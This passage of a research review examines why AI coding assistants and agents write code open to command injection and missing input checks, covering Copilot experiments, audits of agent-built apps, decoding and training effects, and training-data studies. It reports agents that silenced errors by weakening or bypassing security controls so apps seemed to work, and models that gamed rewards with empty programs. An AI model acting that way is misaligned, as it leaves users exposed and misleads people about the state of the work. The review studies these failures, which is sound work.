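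This reduces the disagreement with Perry and colleagues but doesn't remove it, and the most obvious remaining difference is the tasks. Perry and colleagues chose tasks that tested security, where participants without the relevant knowledge may be unable to tell a safe suggestion from an unsafe one. The other experiment used a linked list, a basic data structure in which each item points to the next. In C, the main dangers of a linked list are memory errors. Many of these also make the program crash or give wrong results, so an assistant that helps people write working code may also remove some flaws. Command injection flaws don't show up this way in normal use, and the unsafe ping handler works correctly until someone sends it input containing a semicolon. If this explanation is right, the results from Perry and colleagues are the better guide to the flaws discussed here, but neither experiment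 was designed to test it.

The participants and measures also differed. Sandoval and colleagues tested only students and focused on critical flaws, while Perry and colleagues included professionals and looked at whether each solution was secure. With around 50 people in each study, chance could also explain part of the gap. Both studies used assistants that were far weaker than current ones and mainly completed code.

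### Professionals who were told that security counted

Mousavi and colleagues tested a more recent Copilot, running on GPT-4o. They recruited Java developers through a freelancing website and gave each two tasks, one with Copilot and one without AI. Half used Copilot for the first task and half for the second. The researchers recorded their screens and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for instance because they seemed to have used AI on the task they were supposed to do without it.

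In one task, participants had to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the other, they had to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in a Gmail account. Neither involves a shell command, but the connection task resembles input validation because the program should check that the server's certificate is valid and belongs to the right host. If the developer omits this check, the program still connects and nothing looks wrong, but an attacker can impersonate the server.

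Copilot helped participants write working code, especially in the more complex task. It slightly reduced some insecure patterns but did not significantly improve security overall. The researchers told all 44 participants in advance that they would evaluate the solutions for security, but only two participants explicitly considered security in their prompts. Many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure.

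These developers knew that security counted, so people doing ordinary work may pay even less attention to it. But people doing ordinary work may also have more time, colleagues who review their changes and a better knowledge of the project, so the experiment can't show how many flaws survive in a company's code. *HiLDe* (2025) used instructions closer to everyday conditions. It asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable publishing and didn't explicitly tell them to focus on security. But it compared two assistants, so it can't show how using an assistant compares with working alone.

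### Applications that agents wrote almost entirely

In all of these experiments, a person was directly involved in writing the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined projects in which an agent had done nearly all the work. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions. They kept a project only if AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 projects, including 984 web applications that were online and open to the public.

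The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of these online applications. They ran four combinations of AI agent and security instructions on each one, which produced 11,150 reports in total. After merging duplicates and testing whether an attack would work, two researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 182 of the applications (91%).

Injection flaws appeared in 54% of the applications. That category includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting as well as command injection, and Deng and colleagues don't give a separate rate for each. They mention one command injection vulnerability that gave an attacker full control of an application's server. The 91% isn't comparable with the rates from the GitHub scans, because the researchers examined whole applications, typically with more than 8,000 lines of code, and counted many other problems, such as pages that anyone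 could open without permission.

The audit also contains some evidence about human review. Fifty of the vulnerabilities were in code marked as temporary or unfinished. In one application, the login function let in anyone who entered a registered e-mail address, and a comment on it said that password verification still had to be added. A developer without security training could have spotted this by looking at the code before release.

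Another 100 vulnerabilities appeared when an agent got rid of an error by weakening or bypassing a security control, so to the user the application seemed to work again. In 110 cases, a protection existed in one part of the program but was missing from another. One agent, for example, added a key check for a new group of requests but left 11 older request handlers without it, so a user who tried only the new feature would have seen the check work.

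Half of the 9,041 projects went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that thorough review was unlikely. They studied the projects' code and history, not the developers, so they can't say how often someone read the unsafe code but missed the flaw, and how often nobody read it.

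## Why does a model choose the unsafe line?

A language model writes code by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. That process does not check whether the finished program is secure, so the model writes an unsafe line whenever that line is a likely enough continuation. Experiments have shown that unsafe code elsewhere in a project makes unsafe suggestions more likely. The evidence for other proposed causes is weaker. Models can often recognise the flaws when asked about them, so missing knowledge is probably only part of the problem.

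### How a model picks the next token

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the tokens so far, including the developer's code and anything the model has already written. A decoding method then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Most tokens in a line of code are nearly certain, but security can depend on one or two that aren't. In the ping handler, one such token comes right after `subprocess.run(`, where a square bracket would start a list and a quotation mark would start a string. If the model writes the string `"ping -c 1 " + host`, then the unsafe `shell=True` becomes a likely continuation, because without it Python on Linux would treat the whole string as the name of a single program and the call would fail.

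Suppose that the model has only two options at this point, and that the unsafe one has a probability of 0.6 and the safe one 0.4. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes the unsafe form every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts them first by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

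unsafe share = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same and the model writes the unsafe form 60% of the time. At 0.5, the formula squares them, which raises the unsafe form's probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

| Decoding | Unsafe share if its probability is 0.6 | Unsafe share if its probability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
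| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 45% |

A low temperature makes the output more consistent, which helps security only if the safe form was already more likely. Developers may not know what temperature their assistant uses. When Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in 2021, its default temperature was secret.

### Why a safe top suggestion can hide unsafe ones

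In the ping scenario, most of Copilot's suggestions were unsafe, but the top-ranked one was safe. This can happen because Copilot ranked each suggestion individually. Its score combined the probabilities of all the tokens in a suggestion, according to a Copilot maintainer whom Pearce and colleagues cite.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the model has one way of writing the safe handler, with a probability of 0.30, and seven slightly different ways of writing the unsafe one, each with a probability of 0.10. The safe program ranks first, so a developer who accepts the default gets safe code. However, a program drawn at random is unsafe 70% of the time, and a developer who browses the alternatives will mostly find unsafe code. If a researcher collects all eight versions and removes duplicates, seven of the eight (88%) are unsafe.

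### Which causes have researchers tested?

Probabilities describe how the model picks the unsafe line but don't explain why that line was likely. Researchers have proposed several reasons but have tested only some of them by changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsafe code is common in the training data | Mostly inferred from what models write |
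| The surrounding project contains unsafe code | Experiments in 2021 and 2026 |
| The request doesn't mention the threat | Experiments with mixed results |
| The unsafe version is the shortest complete answer | Inferred from what models write |
| Later training rewards passing tests and not security | No known direct test |

Pearce and colleagues favour the training data as the explanation. They point out that a model like Codex produces the most likely completion, which is not necessarily the best code. Because most of Copilot's shell suggestions were unsafe, they suspect that many of the open-source projects in its training data contain unsafe system calls. They didn't examine that data, however, and the suggestions could have had other causes.

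### Unsafe code in the same file

To find out what affects Copilot's choice, Pearce and colleagues took one SQL task and wrote 16 variants of its prompt, each with one change. The task was to complete a Python program by adding a function that removes an e-mail address from every subscription in a database. The table shows the original prompt and seven of the variants.

| Change to the program | Unsafe suggestions |
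|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Add another function with a safe SQL query | 0 of 18 |
| Add another function with an unsafe SQL query | 17 of 18 |
| Misspell words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
| Remove the comment that describes the task | 13 of 25 |
| Reword that comment | 10 of 25 |
| Name a well-known Python developer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Name Hammond Pearce, who led the study, as the author | 11 of 24 |

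The neighbouring function had by far the largest effect. The model made no unsafe suggestions when that function was safe, and almost all of its suggestions were unsafe when it was not. One would expect this from a system that continues a text in the same manner, since a programmer who concatenates input into one SQL query will probably do so again in the next.

The smaller differences may be due to chance, because each version produced only about 25 suggestions and the researchers compared many versions. Even so, replacing "remove" with "delete" in the comment made the top suggestion unsafe. The experiment covered one task and one early assistant and didn't include shell commands. SQL injection is similar enough to command injection that an unsafe shell call nearby could plausibly have the same effect.

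OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex reported a similar pattern for bugs in general, finding that a model is more likely to write buggy code when the code it is continuing contains bugs (cited in Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*).

### The same experiment on newer models

The effect is still present in recent models, though it appears smaller. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. They removed the vulnerable part of a file, asked a model to replace it from a description that mentioned no attack or defence, then ran functional tests and a working exploit on the result. With only the rest of the file as context, six models wrote working but exploitable code 44% of the time and secure, working code 13% of the time.

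For 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. The researchers gave three of the models the project code needed for a secure solution, then added one of these unsafe examples to the prompt. The share of working but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length, in the same place, raised it by only 0.6 points, so the increase came mostly from the content of the unsafe code rather than the longer prompt.

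In one task on input validation, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the missing part of the GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The library's other readers reject images with a width or height of zero, but its GIF reader didn't, so a zero-width image could make the program divide by zero. In four versions of the prompt, the added project code didn't include a check for zero dimensions, and the model left the check out in every run. When the prompt included the reader for Targa images, the model copied its check and the program was secure in every run.

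*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, is evidence against the idea that models simply copy the code they are shown. It showed models either the flawed or the patched version of 200 functions and checked whether they reproduced the flaw. They reproduced it no less often when shown the patched version. One possible reason is that many patches change only a line or two, so the two versions look nearly the same. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, the neighbouring function showed a complete safe or unsafe way to do almost the same job.

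Agents choose much of their own context by searching a project, so they can come across unsafe examples. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-agent and Claude Code on the tasks and found that 71% of their searches were for functional terms, such as a file format, and 9% were for security terms. The agents read the relevant protective code in only 27–36% of runs. On tasks where the project contained an unsafe example, they read it in 43–51% of runs. They wrote working but exploitable code more often in runs where they read an unsafe example (62% against 48%), but the researchers didn't control what the agents read, so the difference could have another cause.

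Text from outside the project can also steer a model towards unsafe code, as Munir, Quinzan and Roberts found in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026).

### Requests that don't mention the threat

Developers usually describe what a program should do, not how someone might attack it. This could matter most for input validation, where the flaw is often a missing line. A model given the first line of a function that calculates the value of a share sale would naturally continue with the calculation. It would check the price first only if something in the prompt made that likely. This fits the 2021 Copilot results, in which most suggestions for that task lacked the check, while nearly all were safe in the two tasks whose prompts included a request for one.

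Götz and Schaad (2024), in *You still have to study*, varied the amount of security guidance they gave four assistants when building a note-taking application. Their first requests didn't mention security, and for some assistants up to 65% of the resulting code was insecure. If the code had a weakness, they asked for secure code, then added hints, and finally gave full instructions. Almost all the assistants eventually produced code that was close to 100% secure. But the full instructions included the solution, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistants could have found it if the request had just mentioned the threat.

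General instructions have had less effect in other tests. When *Broken by Default* told five models to follow security best practices, the share of vulnerable programs fell by only four percentage points, so leaving security out of the request can't fully explain why models write unsafe code.

Changes in wording that have nothing to do with security can also affect whether a model writes unsafe code. For *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to requests from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether each program works and is secure. They gave the changed requests to three open coding models, using greedy decoding.

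One request was for a C++ function that runs `ls -l` in a directory named by the user, similar to the directory task in the first Copilot study. Qwen3-Coder wrote a safe version that passed the directory as a separate argument. The researchers then changed "path" to "LotY" in one sentence of the request, and the model joined the directory to a shell command instead.

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the change removed a clue that the directory was untrusted. That seems doubtful, because the changed request still described the directory as "user-provided" in two places. The safe and unsafe versions may instead have been almost equally likely. Under greedy decoding, raising the unsafe version's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the output from safe to unsafe. But this can't explain all the results, because some small changes also had a clear effect when the researchers sampled ten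 programs per request at a temperature of 0.8.

### The shortest complete answer

Unsafe code is often shorter, as with `eval` in the calculator and `system` in C, and leaving out a validation check always saves code.

Length doesn't explain every case, however. Here are the unsafe and safe ping calls in Python:

```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])
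```

In Python, the safe call is six characters shorter than the unsafe one. If models are more likely to produce shorter code, this may be one reason BaxBench found so little command injection in Python and much more in JavaScript, but the languages also differ in other ways.

Ordinary decoding also has no rule that favours short programs, because it picks one token at a time and never compares the lengths of complete answers. A short form could still become likely if programmers use it more often because it is short, but then length would affect the model's choice only through the training data. To test whether length has a separate effect, researchers would need to compare safe and unsafe versions that are equally common but differ in length. No such experiment appears to exist.

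### Training that rewards passing tests

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. If the grader runs only functional tests, a ping handler vulnerable to command injection gets the same score as a secure one.

This kind of training could strengthen a habit that the model already has. Suppose that a model writes a working but unsafe program 30% of the time, a working and safe one 20% of the time, and a broken one 50% of the time. Each working program earns a reward of 1 and each broken one earns 0, so the average is 0.5. In policy gradient, a basic training method, the push towards a program is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In this simplified case, that gives:

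- unsafe program: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- safe program: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10

Both the safe and unsafe programs become more common at the expense of the broken one, but the unsafe program gains more because it was already more common. If the safe program had been more common, it would have gained more from the same training. Real training is more complicated, so this calculation shows only that test-based rewards could increase the share of unsafe programs.

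Tests can also directly penalise security checks that are too strict. Yu and colleagues found that adding a security reminder lowered the share of working programs by 1.8 percentage points, because some programs rejected valid input.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward that includes security:

reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

With this formula, a working program scores 1 if the analyser Bandit finds no problems and can score as little as 0.6 if it finds any. In the pilot, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program had the same security score and the pilot couldn't show whether the extra term changes what a model writes.

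Models can adapt to a reward in unwanted ways. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes models that learned to write empty programs or comments when the reward covered only code quality. It also notes that none of the leading methods it highlights has reported effects on qualities it doesn't target. Training for correctness could therefore make security worse without anyone measuring it.

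Later agent scores are consistent with this explanation. In Endor Labs' tests, Claude models first got better at writing working code while the share of that code that was secure stayed flat. That share rose only in later versions. The scores contain no information about how Anthropic's training changed, so they can't establish whether rewards caused either result.

### Do models recognise their own flaws?

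Models can often recognize flaws in their own code when they review it, so a lack of security knowledge alone does not explain why they write unsafe code. *Broken by Default* had five models review the security of their own code, using 89 of the programs with mathematically proved flaws. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

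These figures are hard to interpret without the same models' false-alarm rates, because a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Models also miss some of their own mistakes. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, for example, GPT-4o repeatedly approved its own faulty redirect check. Still, the result suggests that a model can have relevant knowledge and not apply it while writing code.

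*SPLASH* uses this difference to find flaws. It gives a model a finished program with instructions to review its security, then measures how likely the model is to reproduce each token. It repeats this with instructions to review style and subtracts one set of scores from the other. A token that is much less likely under the security instructions than under the style instructions may be part of a flaw. The study concludes that capable models have security knowledge, but that it is "inactive" while they write code.

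*SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation separate from the 2025 study, tries to measure the gap. It subtracts the rate at which models write working, secure code from their scores on questions about secure coding. The gap was 47.9 percentage points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. These figures overstate the failure to apply security knowledge, because programs that don't work also lower the rate. This is probably part of why the gap is larger on BaxBench, where the model has to write a complete server.

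### A danger noticed and then forgotten

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so researchers can check whether a model had already identified a flaw that appears in its code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3.6. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied subdomain. In its reasoning, the model noted that `#` and `?` would make the subdomain invalid. It then drafted a check that rejected only slashes and empty text, reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged.

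If the trusted domain is example.com, an attacker can enter `evil.com#` as the subdomain, and the program produces `https://evil.com#.example.com`. In a web address, `#` ends the part that identifies the server and page, so a request goes to evil.com. The model had the information it needed for this check but left the check out of the code.

Han and colleagues also tested six open reasoning models on 173 tasks and searched the reasoning for words related to "secure" and "vulnerable". Even when those words appeared, 5–61% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning behind secure programs was usually at least as likely to contain those words as the reasoning behind insecure ones. But a word search doesn't show whether the model had identified the right danger, so the example is better evidence than the totals.

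### What the model represents internally

Researchers have also looked for signs of security knowledge in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. This requires access to these numbers, so the studies use open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Wendlinger and colleagues compared models' hidden states for pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure. They associate the direction of the average difference with security. In Llama 3.1, different kinds of flaw, including unsafe `eval` and missing input validation, also formed partly separate groups. The researchers conclude that models are "often aware" of flaws as they write them. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) likewise found that a simple classifier could detect vulnerable code from a model's hidden states.

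Such a signal can appear even before the model writes any code. Sternfeld and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden state at the end of the request to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Flaw | Predicting working and secure code | Predicting working code |
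|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Inadequate input validation | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Injection through `eval` | 0.71 | 0.67 |

For command injection, the hidden state seems to contain some information about security as well as about whether the program will work. For input validation, the two scores are almost the same, so the classifier may be detecting only that the task is going badly. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model decides the overall structure of a function early, including whether to add a check, and leaves details such as which algorithm to use until later. They haven't yet tested this explanation.

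A classifier can find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use to choose its next token. To see whether their security direction affects the output, Wendlinger and colleagues added it to the hidden states while six models wrote code. The share of working, secure programs rose in all six, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting the direction should have lowered the share, but did in only four. The direction therefore has some influence, but adding or subtracting it doesn't reliably switch a model between safe and unsafe code.

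Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested more directly whether the parts of a model that contain information about code safety also influence its preference for safe code. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each of five kinds of flaw, including code injection, they ranked 256 heads by how well a classifier could distinguish safe from vulnerable code using that head alone. They then switched off one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the safe version changed. The size of this change was almost completely unrelated to how well the classifier had done with that head.

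Yan and Yao also adjusted the heads while the model wrote code for 51 code-injection tasks. Without any adjustment, CodeQL flagged 51% of the programs. Adjusting the heads that best indicated whether code was secure lowered this to 45%. Adjusting the heads with the most influence lowered it to 33%, but also cut the share of correct programs from 25% to 10%. When they added another adjustment to preserve correctness, CodeQL flagged 37% of the programs, and 27% of all programs were correct.

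## How much of the habit comes from public code?

Models almost certainly learned the unsafe shell call from public code, which makes up much of their training data. It is much less clear how much the frequency of such calls in a model's output depends on their frequency in public code. Researchers have found plenty of insecure public code, but they have rarely counted unsafe shell calls in a way that allows comparison with model output. No one seems to have published an experiment that changed the share of unsafe calls in a model's training data and measured the effect.

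### From suggestions back to training data

One explanation is that assistants write unsafe shell calls and leave out input checks because public code does. This is hard to deny in a loose sense, since a model that had never seen `shell=True` would be unlikely to write it. To be useful, the claim has to mean that if a larger share of the shell calls in the training data were safe, and nothing else changed, the model would write safe ones more often.

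Pearce and colleagues note that GitHub acknowledged from the start, in its 2021 description of Copilot, that the training data included public code with insecure patterns and that Copilot might reproduce them. Because Copilot's shell suggestions were mostly unsafe, they inferred that the open-source projects behind those suggestions contained unsafe calls.

A high share of unsafe code in an assistant's output can't show how common unsafe code was in the training data, partly because decoding changes the proportions. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a model that learned a 69% probability of unsafe code would produce it 83% of the time, which was Copilot's rate in the command-injection scenarios. Copilot's temperature was secret, so nobody outside the company could calculate the learned probability from its suggestions.

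The prompt also affects how safe the suggestions are. Whether Copilot's SQL suggestions were safe depended almost entirely on whether a neighbouring function was safe. In one task involving passwords, Copilot wrote credentials directly into the code in 11 of 22 suggestions, but in only 1 of 22 when the program already loaded its database credentials from environment variables. Pearce and colleagues suspect that good practice tends to appear next to other good practice in public code. If so, the model learned which pieces of code go together, and a single percentage of unsafe code can't describe what it learned.

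Inferences about training data from a model's output can also go wrong in simpler ways. Pearce and colleagues write that Copilot did worst on an SQL task with a standalone function, and suggest that programmers build queries more carefully inside web handlers. Copilot's top suggestion was unsafe for the standalone function and safe for both web handlers. But across all suggestions, the standalone function did best, with 12 of 25 unsafe (48%), compared with 8 of 12 (67%) and 13 of 20 (65%) for the handlers. The top suggestions and the full set therefore support opposite guesses about the training data.

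### Insecure answers on Stack Overflow

Researchers need to look at public code directly to test the claim. Many have studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Developers copy its answers into their own projects, so one insecure answer can enter a training set many times. According to *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024), Verdi and colleagues found a substantial number of insecure C++ snippets copied from the site into GitHub projects.

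The same paper reports the largest count for Python, which Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz made in 2019. They searched 529,054 blocks of code from 44,966 answers for six insecure practices, including code injection, and 3,685 blocks contained at least one. That is 0.7% of the blocks and at most 8% of the answers. Most blocks of code have nothing to do with security, so a low percentage was almost guaranteed.

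*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) looked only at answers about security and found that at least 41% of those posted each year were insecure. Among posts about encrypted connections, 355 of 505 (70%) were insecure. Insecure answers also had many near-copies. Of the study's 953 groups of similar snippets, 587 were secure, 326 insecure and 40 mixed.

The inheritance claim depends on what share of the public programs that pass outside input to a command do so unsafely, and neither percentage measures that. Rahman and colleagues' denominator is far too broad, and the study of security answers is mainly useful as evidence that people readily publish and repeat bad advice.

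These counts also go out of date. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, reviewed 42 studies of the security of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of them on newer data. Four gave significantly different results, including the one by Rahman and colleagues. In C and C++, the share of vulnerable snippets had gone up. Individual answers change as well. One C++ answer from January 2013 had three flaws until an edit in July 2020 removed two. All three would have been in the training data of a model trained on a 2019 copy of the site.

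### Calls to other programs in published packages

PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, is a better source of evidence on shell calls. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell, 2021) reports that Bandit produced more than 749,000 warnings across 197,726 packages, with at least one warning in about 46% of them. Injection warnings were among the most common, notably those involving `subprocess`.

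These results show that Python packages start other programs very often, but not how often they do it dangerously, so they are only indirect evidence for inheritance. Bandit gives one warning when a program imports `subprocess`, another when it starts a program without a shell, and a third when it uses a bare program name to do so. The repaired ping handler does all three, so it would get at least as many warnings as the unsafe version. Bandit also can't detect whether a command contains outside input.

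For JavaScript, the evidence is mostly about input validation. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a study of 8,107 public GitHub Actions (small programs that automate work on a project) written in JavaScript. CWE-20, improper input validation, was among the flaws detected most often, both in that study and in their own JavaScript samples. They think such public code probably influences what models write. But CWE-20 is a broad category, so the two high counts may cover quite different mistakes.

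### Known vulnerabilities in a training set

Companies rarely publish their training data, but some open projects do. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) audited The Stack v2, a collection of public code that researchers assembled to train code models. The full collection has 582,933,549 distinct files. A smaller version, from which its makers removed near-duplicates and low-quality files, has 87,175,702.

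There were too many files to read, so Jahanshahi and Mockus checked each file's history instead. They computed the file's fingerprint and looked it up in World of Code, an archive that tracks changes across nearly all public projects. If a developer had later changed the file, the researchers searched the description of that change for words such as "fix" or for a CVE number, which identifies a published vulnerability.

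In the smaller collection, about 10% of the files had a newer version, and about 14% of those had received a fix. This implies that around 1.3 million files contain a bug that somebody has already fixed. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, so many of the fixed versions existed years before the collection appeared in 2024.

Far fewer files had known security flaws. The researchers found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that developers later changed to fix a published vulnerability. These files covered 6,947 different vulnerabilities. A few of the files may have been harmless, because a change that fixes a vulnerability can also alter files that don't contain it.

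The true number of insecure files is probably much higher. The method finds a flaw only if somebody discovered it, reported it, fixed it and mentioned its CVE number. More than half of the files in each collection were first versions that nobody changed, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that few people used them. A personal script among them that joins a file name to a shell command will almost never get a CVE number.

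The audit doesn't break flaws down by type, so it gives no rate for command injection or missing input checks. It also didn't examine any model's output. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that direct evidence linking flaws in the training data to flaws in generated code is "currently lacking".

### Comparing models with Stack Overflow answers

If models simply reproduced the habits of public code, their answers should resemble human answers to the same questions. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) compared the two on 31 programming tasks, most of them related to security. For each task, Rashidi searched Stack Overflow and kept the largest block of code from each suitable answer with a positive score, which gave 117 human samples. Nine models with downloadable weights produced 411 samples in response to requests that didn't mention security.

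Rashidi scored each sample with regular expressions that look for signs of safe or unsafe practice. The security score was the fraction of the task's safe patterns that appeared, minus the fraction of its unsafe ones. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and they averaged 0.12 for people and 0.40 for models.

The table shows the results that matter most here, converted from percentages into counts.

| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
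|---|---|---|
| Joins input into an SQL query | 2 of 16 | 0 of 52 |
| Uses a strong password hash (Python) | 1 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Sets `shell=True` | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
| Passes the command as a list | 1 of 7 | 2 of 12 |
| Checks the input to the command | 0 of 7 | 3 of 12 |

The rate of joining input into SQL was 12% among people and zero among models, while the rate of enabling the shell was 14% among people and 42% among models. Rashidi concludes that models do better where the safe choice is a well-known library function, but lose that advantage where the programmer has to anticipate a threat the request didn't mention.

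The SQL result rests on only two human answers, both in Python, where the comparison is 2 of 8 against 0 of 14. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 12% of the time. The result is more believable because BaxBench also found very little SQL injection in most of its applications. The gap in password hashing is far too large to be chance, but at least four of the six human answers matched neither the pattern for strong hashing nor the one for weak hashing. Some of them may have been answering a different question.

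Even if both results are right, they rule out only the possibility that models simply repeat old, upvoted Stack Overflow answers. Stack Overflow is a small part of public code, and its popular answers tend to be old. Models also learn from newer projects and documentation, so they could have stopped concatenating input into SQL queries because most newer public code no longer does it.

### Nineteen answers about a shell command

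The shell result would be more surprising, because it suggests that models are worse than the code they learned from, but it depends on 19 answers. If people and models were equally likely to set `shell=True`, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 24% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). The same calculation gives 23% for the last row of the table, where the models did better than people, so the evidence for that difference is about as strong as the evidence for the shell result.

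The 12 model answers are also not fully independent, because Rashidi asked models the same question more than once. A study would need about 40 independent answers from each group to distinguish reliably between true rates of 14% and 42%.

The patterns themselves are another problem. At least five of the seven human answers and five of the 12 model answers matched neither `shell=True` nor the argument list, so the table doesn't show how they started the program, if they did. One of the model answers that Rashidi prints works like this, in shortened form:

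```python
command = ["wc", "-l", filename]
subprocess.run(command, check=True)
```

This call is safe from command injection, but a pattern that requires the square bracket directly after `subprocess.run(` would not match it. Rashidi doesn't print the patterns, so it isn't certain this happened, but a mismatch like this would explain why so few answers were counted as using a list.

The human answers may contain the opposite error, unsafe code that the search missed. Older Python code often runs commands with `os.system`, which always uses a shell, but a search for `shell=True` doesn't find it. If some of the five unmatched human answers used `os.system`, the true share of unsafe human answers was higher than 14%, and the gap could vanish or reverse. A text search also can't reliably distinguish a fixed command from one that contains a visitor's input.

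The task's title, "Running a shell command with user input", may also have encouraged the unsafe form, since a model that takes it literally will start a shell. Rashidi's explanation also fits this task poorly, because argument lists are as standard in Python as parameterised queries are in database libraries, and a programmer can use either without thinking about a particular attack. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models are more prone than people to use the shell unsafely.

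### Old mistakes in C and C++

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot on known human mistakes, which gives more direct evidence of whether it inherits them from public code. Copilot repeated a third of the mistakes but wrote the developers' fix in a quarter of cases. Such fixes should have been rare if it had only copied what people wrote first.

Copilot was more likely to repeat older flaws and to write the fix for recent ones, even though the fixes for older flaws had been public for longer. One explanation is that copies of the flawed code had also had longer to spread. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe earlier research on such "orphan vulnerabilities", which survive in copied code after the original project has fixed them. A training set could therefore contain many more copies of the flaw than of the fix.

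Other explanations are possible. Older flaws may differ in type from newer ones, or may occur in code whose style makes a model more likely to suggest outdated functions. The prompts came from the flawed version of each file, so the surrounding code could have made the mistake more likely even if that file was not in Copilot's training data.

The collection of flaws that Asare and colleagues used ends in 2019, two years before Copilot appeared, so Copilot's training data could have included both the vulnerable and fixed versions of every file. Repeating the test with mistakes made after a model's training data ends would rule out memorization of those files. If the model still repeated about a third of the mistakes, they would have to come from a general habit.

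### Does less public code make a language safer?

Two studies appear to disagree about what happens when a model is trained on little code of a certain kind. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues gave five models the same ten scenarios in four languages. Depending on the model, 83–90% of the JavaScript samples had at least one weakness, compared with 40–59% of the Go samples. The researchers suggest that the models may have been trained on fewer insecure examples in Go because there is less public Go code.

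In BaxBench, by contrast, Vero and colleagues found that models wrote fewer working programs in less popular languages and more complex frameworks, such as PHP's Lumen and Rust's Actix. A larger share of those working programs also had flaws.

The explanation for Go has a logical gap, because a smaller amount of public code contains fewer safe examples as well as fewer unsafe ones. Suppose that a model is trained on 10,000 shell calls in one language and 1,000 in another, and that 60% are unsafe in both. The training data contains 6,000 unsafe calls in the first language and 600 in the second, but it supports predicting the unsafe form 60% of the time in either. Having less public code would make suggestions safer only if a smaller share of it were unsafe.

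The measurements are doubtful too. CodeQL missed some weaknesses in the Go samples, so the researchers wrote an extra script to find three types of flaw, none of which was command injection. CodeQL's rules also differ between languages, and much of JavaScript's high rate came from the broad CWE-20 label. The rates for Python were 52–81%, well below JavaScript's, although Python also has plenty of public code.

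BaxBench includes several frameworks for the same language, which makes it possible to separate popularity from language. The table uses each framework's GitHub stars as a rough guide to its popularity. The rates are for working programs that could contain the flaw.

| Framework | Stars | Command injection | Input validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (Python) | 82,100 | 1% | 14% |
| FastAPI (Python) | 80,300 | 1% | 13% |
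| Flask (Python) | 68,700 | 5% | 18% |
| aiohttp (Python) | 15,400 | 1% | 26% |
| Nest (JavaScript) | 69,100 | 19% | 45% |
| Express (JavaScript) | 66,200 | 18% | 9% |
| Koa (JavaScript) | 35,300 | 19% | 30% |
| Fastify (JavaScript) | 32,900 | 15% | 3% |
| Gin (Go) | 80,000 | 0% | 32% |
| Fiber (Go) | 34,800 | 0% | 48% |

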